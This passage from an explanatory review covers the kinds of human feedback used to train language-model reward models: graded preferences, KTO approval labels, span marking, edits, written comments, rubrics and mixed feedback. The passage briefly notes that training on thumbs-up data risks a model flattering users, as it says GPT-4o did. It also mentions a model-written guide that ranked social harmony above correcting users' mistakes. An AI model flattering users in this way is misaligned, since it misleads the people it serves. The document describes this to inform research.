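Labelers estimated that giving an amount made each judgment take roughly 6–10% longer, though Whitfill and Slocum describe this estimate as anecdotal. If the estimate is right, the $10,000 that bought 16,667 two-minute comparisons in the earlier example would buy about 15,150 to 15,700 with amounts, a small reduction in exchange for knowing which preferences matter most.

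Results from NVIDIA also suggest that developers can use information about how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than another. A reward model trained without these grades scored 91.5 on RewardBench, a test of reward models. One trained with "much better" pairs given three times the weight of "slightly better" pairs scored 92.7. Another way of using the same grades brought no improvement, so the benefit depends on the training method.

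The grades are less precise than amounts of money, and annotators often disagreed about them. Before Wang and colleagues discarded outliers, agreement was only 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These results weaken the survey's claim without refuting it. Richer feedback still takes extra effort, but asking annotators *how much* better an answer is seems to add little work once they have read both answers. This isn't true of every kind of feedback, because an annotator who has to write a better answer faces a new task.

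### Approval of single answers

Developers can also collect simpler feedback than comparisons. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, cite the survey when they say that preferences are scarce and expensive to collect. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a label for whether an answer is desirable. Like DPO, it works without a reward model.

The method borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. For each answer, let r be the log of its current probability divided by its probability under the starting model. Let z be the reference point, an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. Training tries to raise

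value of an approved answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r − z)))

value of a rejected answer = 1 / (1 + e^(β(r − z)))

where β controls how quickly the value levels off. The curve is flat at both ends, so an approved answer that the model finds extremely unlikely has almost no influence on training. This protects the model from mistaken clicks, but it can also make the model ignore correct labels on difficult examples.

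KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test on school mathematics problems, KTO scored 53.5% and DPO scored 40.0%. When Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one answer per prompt, which halved the data and left no pairs, KTO still scored 50.0%.

These results don't show how well approvals from real people work. The researchers made most of their labels by splitting existing comparisons, counting the preferred answer as desirable and the other as undesirable, so someone had already compared the answers. The losing answer may also be good, and an annotator who saw it alone might have approved it.

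Approval labels also depend on how strict the annotator is. In the survey's example, an annotator who approves anything with some value will approve A every time and B 40% of the time, so A looks better. An annotator who approves only excellent answers will never approve A but will still approve B 40% of the time, so B looks better.

Researchers took up the method quickly. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) applied it to image generators, and *SLIME* (2026) discusses it alongside DPO as an established approach. Its natural source of data is the thumbs-up button, but training on that data risks making a model flatter users, as GPT-4o did.

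### Marking and correcting parts of an answer

An approval or a comparison applies to the whole answer, even if only one sentence is wrong. The survey predicted that feedback on particular passages would cost more, although one of the papers it cited had already measured how long such feedback takes. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked workers to mark three kinds of fault in answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable claims, and missing information. This took about 6 minutes per question, roughly the same as comparing answers, while writing an answer from scratch took about 15.

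Workers marked one answer in the time they took to compare four, so marking took about four times as long per answer. But marking produced clearer data. Workers agreed more about specific faults than about which answer was better overall. A reward model trained on the comparisons predicted people's choices 57.2% of the time, while one trained to recognise the more complete answer was right 70.9% of the time.

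Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of three kinds of fault and used all three to train a small language model. It made fewer factual errors than a model trained on comparisons, and its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. People preferred its answers overall for 61 of the 200 test questions and the other model's for 49, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

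Separate scores also have to be combined. When the researchers gave more weight to relevance, answers became shorter and left out more information. The model copied long stretches of its sources when they removed the relevance score. Marked passages show where the faults are, but somebody still has to decide how much each kind of fault matters, which is what willingness to pay is meant to measure.

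Corrections show what the annotator wanted instead of the original answer. A reward model can learn from them by scoring the corrected answer above the original. For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA had one group of annotators comment on answers and another group edit the answers to follow the comments. This produced 81,642 answers with comments but only 14,461 with edits. NVIDIA had excluded answers that were already perfect or too poor to repair.

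Editing also caused a problem that clicking does not. In early work, many editors ignored the comments and changed what they thought needed changing. These edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the comments lengthened them by 33. The researchers suspect that editors found it easier to delete text than to write it. If so, training a model on the edits that ignored the comments could teach it to write shorter answers, even though the editors cut text only to save effort.

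### Written comments

The survey listed training reward models on written comments as a gap, and researchers have since begun to do this for language models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* included people's written reasons for their choices, and Wang and colleagues trained a model to write such a reason before naming the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0.

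Surprisingly, explanations made the model worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model could infer why people preferred an answer more effectively on its own than by learning from their explanations. The explanations may also have been inaccurate, since people in the earlier experiment with swapped answers readily justified choices they had never made. But a larger dataset might give a different result, because this one had only about 6,600 tasks, and training on up to three reasons per task instead of one raised the score from 86.1 to 88.1.

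The reasons are still useful to developers because they can show why an annotator preferred a response, such as for its correctness or its length, which a comparison alone doesn't record. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, where annotators wrote only a sentence or two, Wang and colleagues found words associated with correctness in 49% of the reasons and words associated with length in 31%.

Reward models that write a critique before giving a verdict have since become common. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, describes many. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) and *EnGRICH* (October 2026) bring people's written feedback into such models.

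Other researchers skip the reward model. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model to produce answers that would receive a given comment, so users can later ask for answers that deserve praise. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model revise its answer after reading a comment, then train it to give the revised answer on the first attempt. In a second method, the model also learns to predict the comment.

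Work on written comments was active by 2025 and has continued since, but much of it doesn't need people to write the comments. Song and colleagues count automated judges among the sources. A model that learns from model-written comments on mathematics may still fail to interpret an annotator who writes "a bit cold".

### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often with points attached. People can write it and a model can apply it, as with the written principles behind AI feedback. For a question about medication, a rubric might give 5 points for the right dose, 3 for a warning about interactions and 1 for plain language. An answer with the right dose in plain language scores 6, and one with the warning and plain language but the wrong dose scores 4.

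Unlike comparisons, the points show how much weight the writer gave a correct dose relative to clear prose. But adding them up can mislead. An answer with the wrong dose may be worthless, or worse, and still get 4 out of 9. The writer has to anticipate such cases or let one criterion overrule the rest.

In 2025, *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* described detailed rubrics as one of the usual ways to produce scores. *EnGRICH* cites 2026 research on training rubric-based reward models for tasks that have no automatic check. Who writes the criteria also matters, since a model wrote the guide that put social harmony above correcting users' mistakes.

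### Combining several types

If each type of feedback has different weaknesses, developers might do better with a mixture. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which survey co-author David Lindner helped to write, offered a single interface for collecting five types. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues compared six types in ten simulated control tasks, such as walking and driving. They tested ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two forms of *descriptive* feedback, which judges a kind of situation rather than a single attempt.

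Descriptive feedback generally worked best, and it was more robust when Metz and colleagues added errors. Comparisons had no special advantage. When they averaged the reward models for all six feedback types, the combined model matched the best single type in one task but did no better than the average type in another.

These results provide little guidance on what kinds of feedback to ask people for. A program generated all the feedback from the true rewards or from expert behaviour, and the experiments did not involve language models. Each type of feedback also had about the same number of examples, which ignores the extra effort a person needs to give a demonstration rather than click on an answer. Descriptive feedback would be especially hard to collect in practice, because a person could not calculate the average reward of thousands of similar situations as the program could.

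NVIDIA's test used real annotators and language models. The same people rated and compared the same answers, so Wang and colleagues could compare the two formats fairly. The best reward model trained on ratings scored 93.0, and the best one trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7. Training first on ratings and then on comparisons gave 93.7. The formats seem to carry slightly different information, since annotators consistently preferred one of two answers in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating. But the gain from combining the formats was small, and the survey's question of which type or mixture is best remains open.

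### When the right option is missing

Any list of options can leave out the one an annotator needs. Suppose an annotator has to label an answer "harmful" or "harmless" and thinks it is misleading but not dangerous. She chooses "harmless", and the model learns that misleading answers are acceptable. The survey calls this *choice set misspecification*. Training treats her choice as if she had considered only the options on the screen, though she had another in mind.

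A comparison between two terrible answers has the same fault, because choosing the less terrible one looks like approval. *HelpSteer2-Preference* therefore let annotators choose "Neither response is valid". It offered no tie option, so that they would look harder for differences. Wang and colleagues then excluded the "neither" verdicts from the data, so the reward model never learned that both answers were bad. Approval labels would have kept that information, since an annotator can reject both.

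Language model researchers seem to have given this problem much less attention than approvals or written comments. A developer can partly address it with little effort by adding a box marked "none of these" and counting how often people use it.
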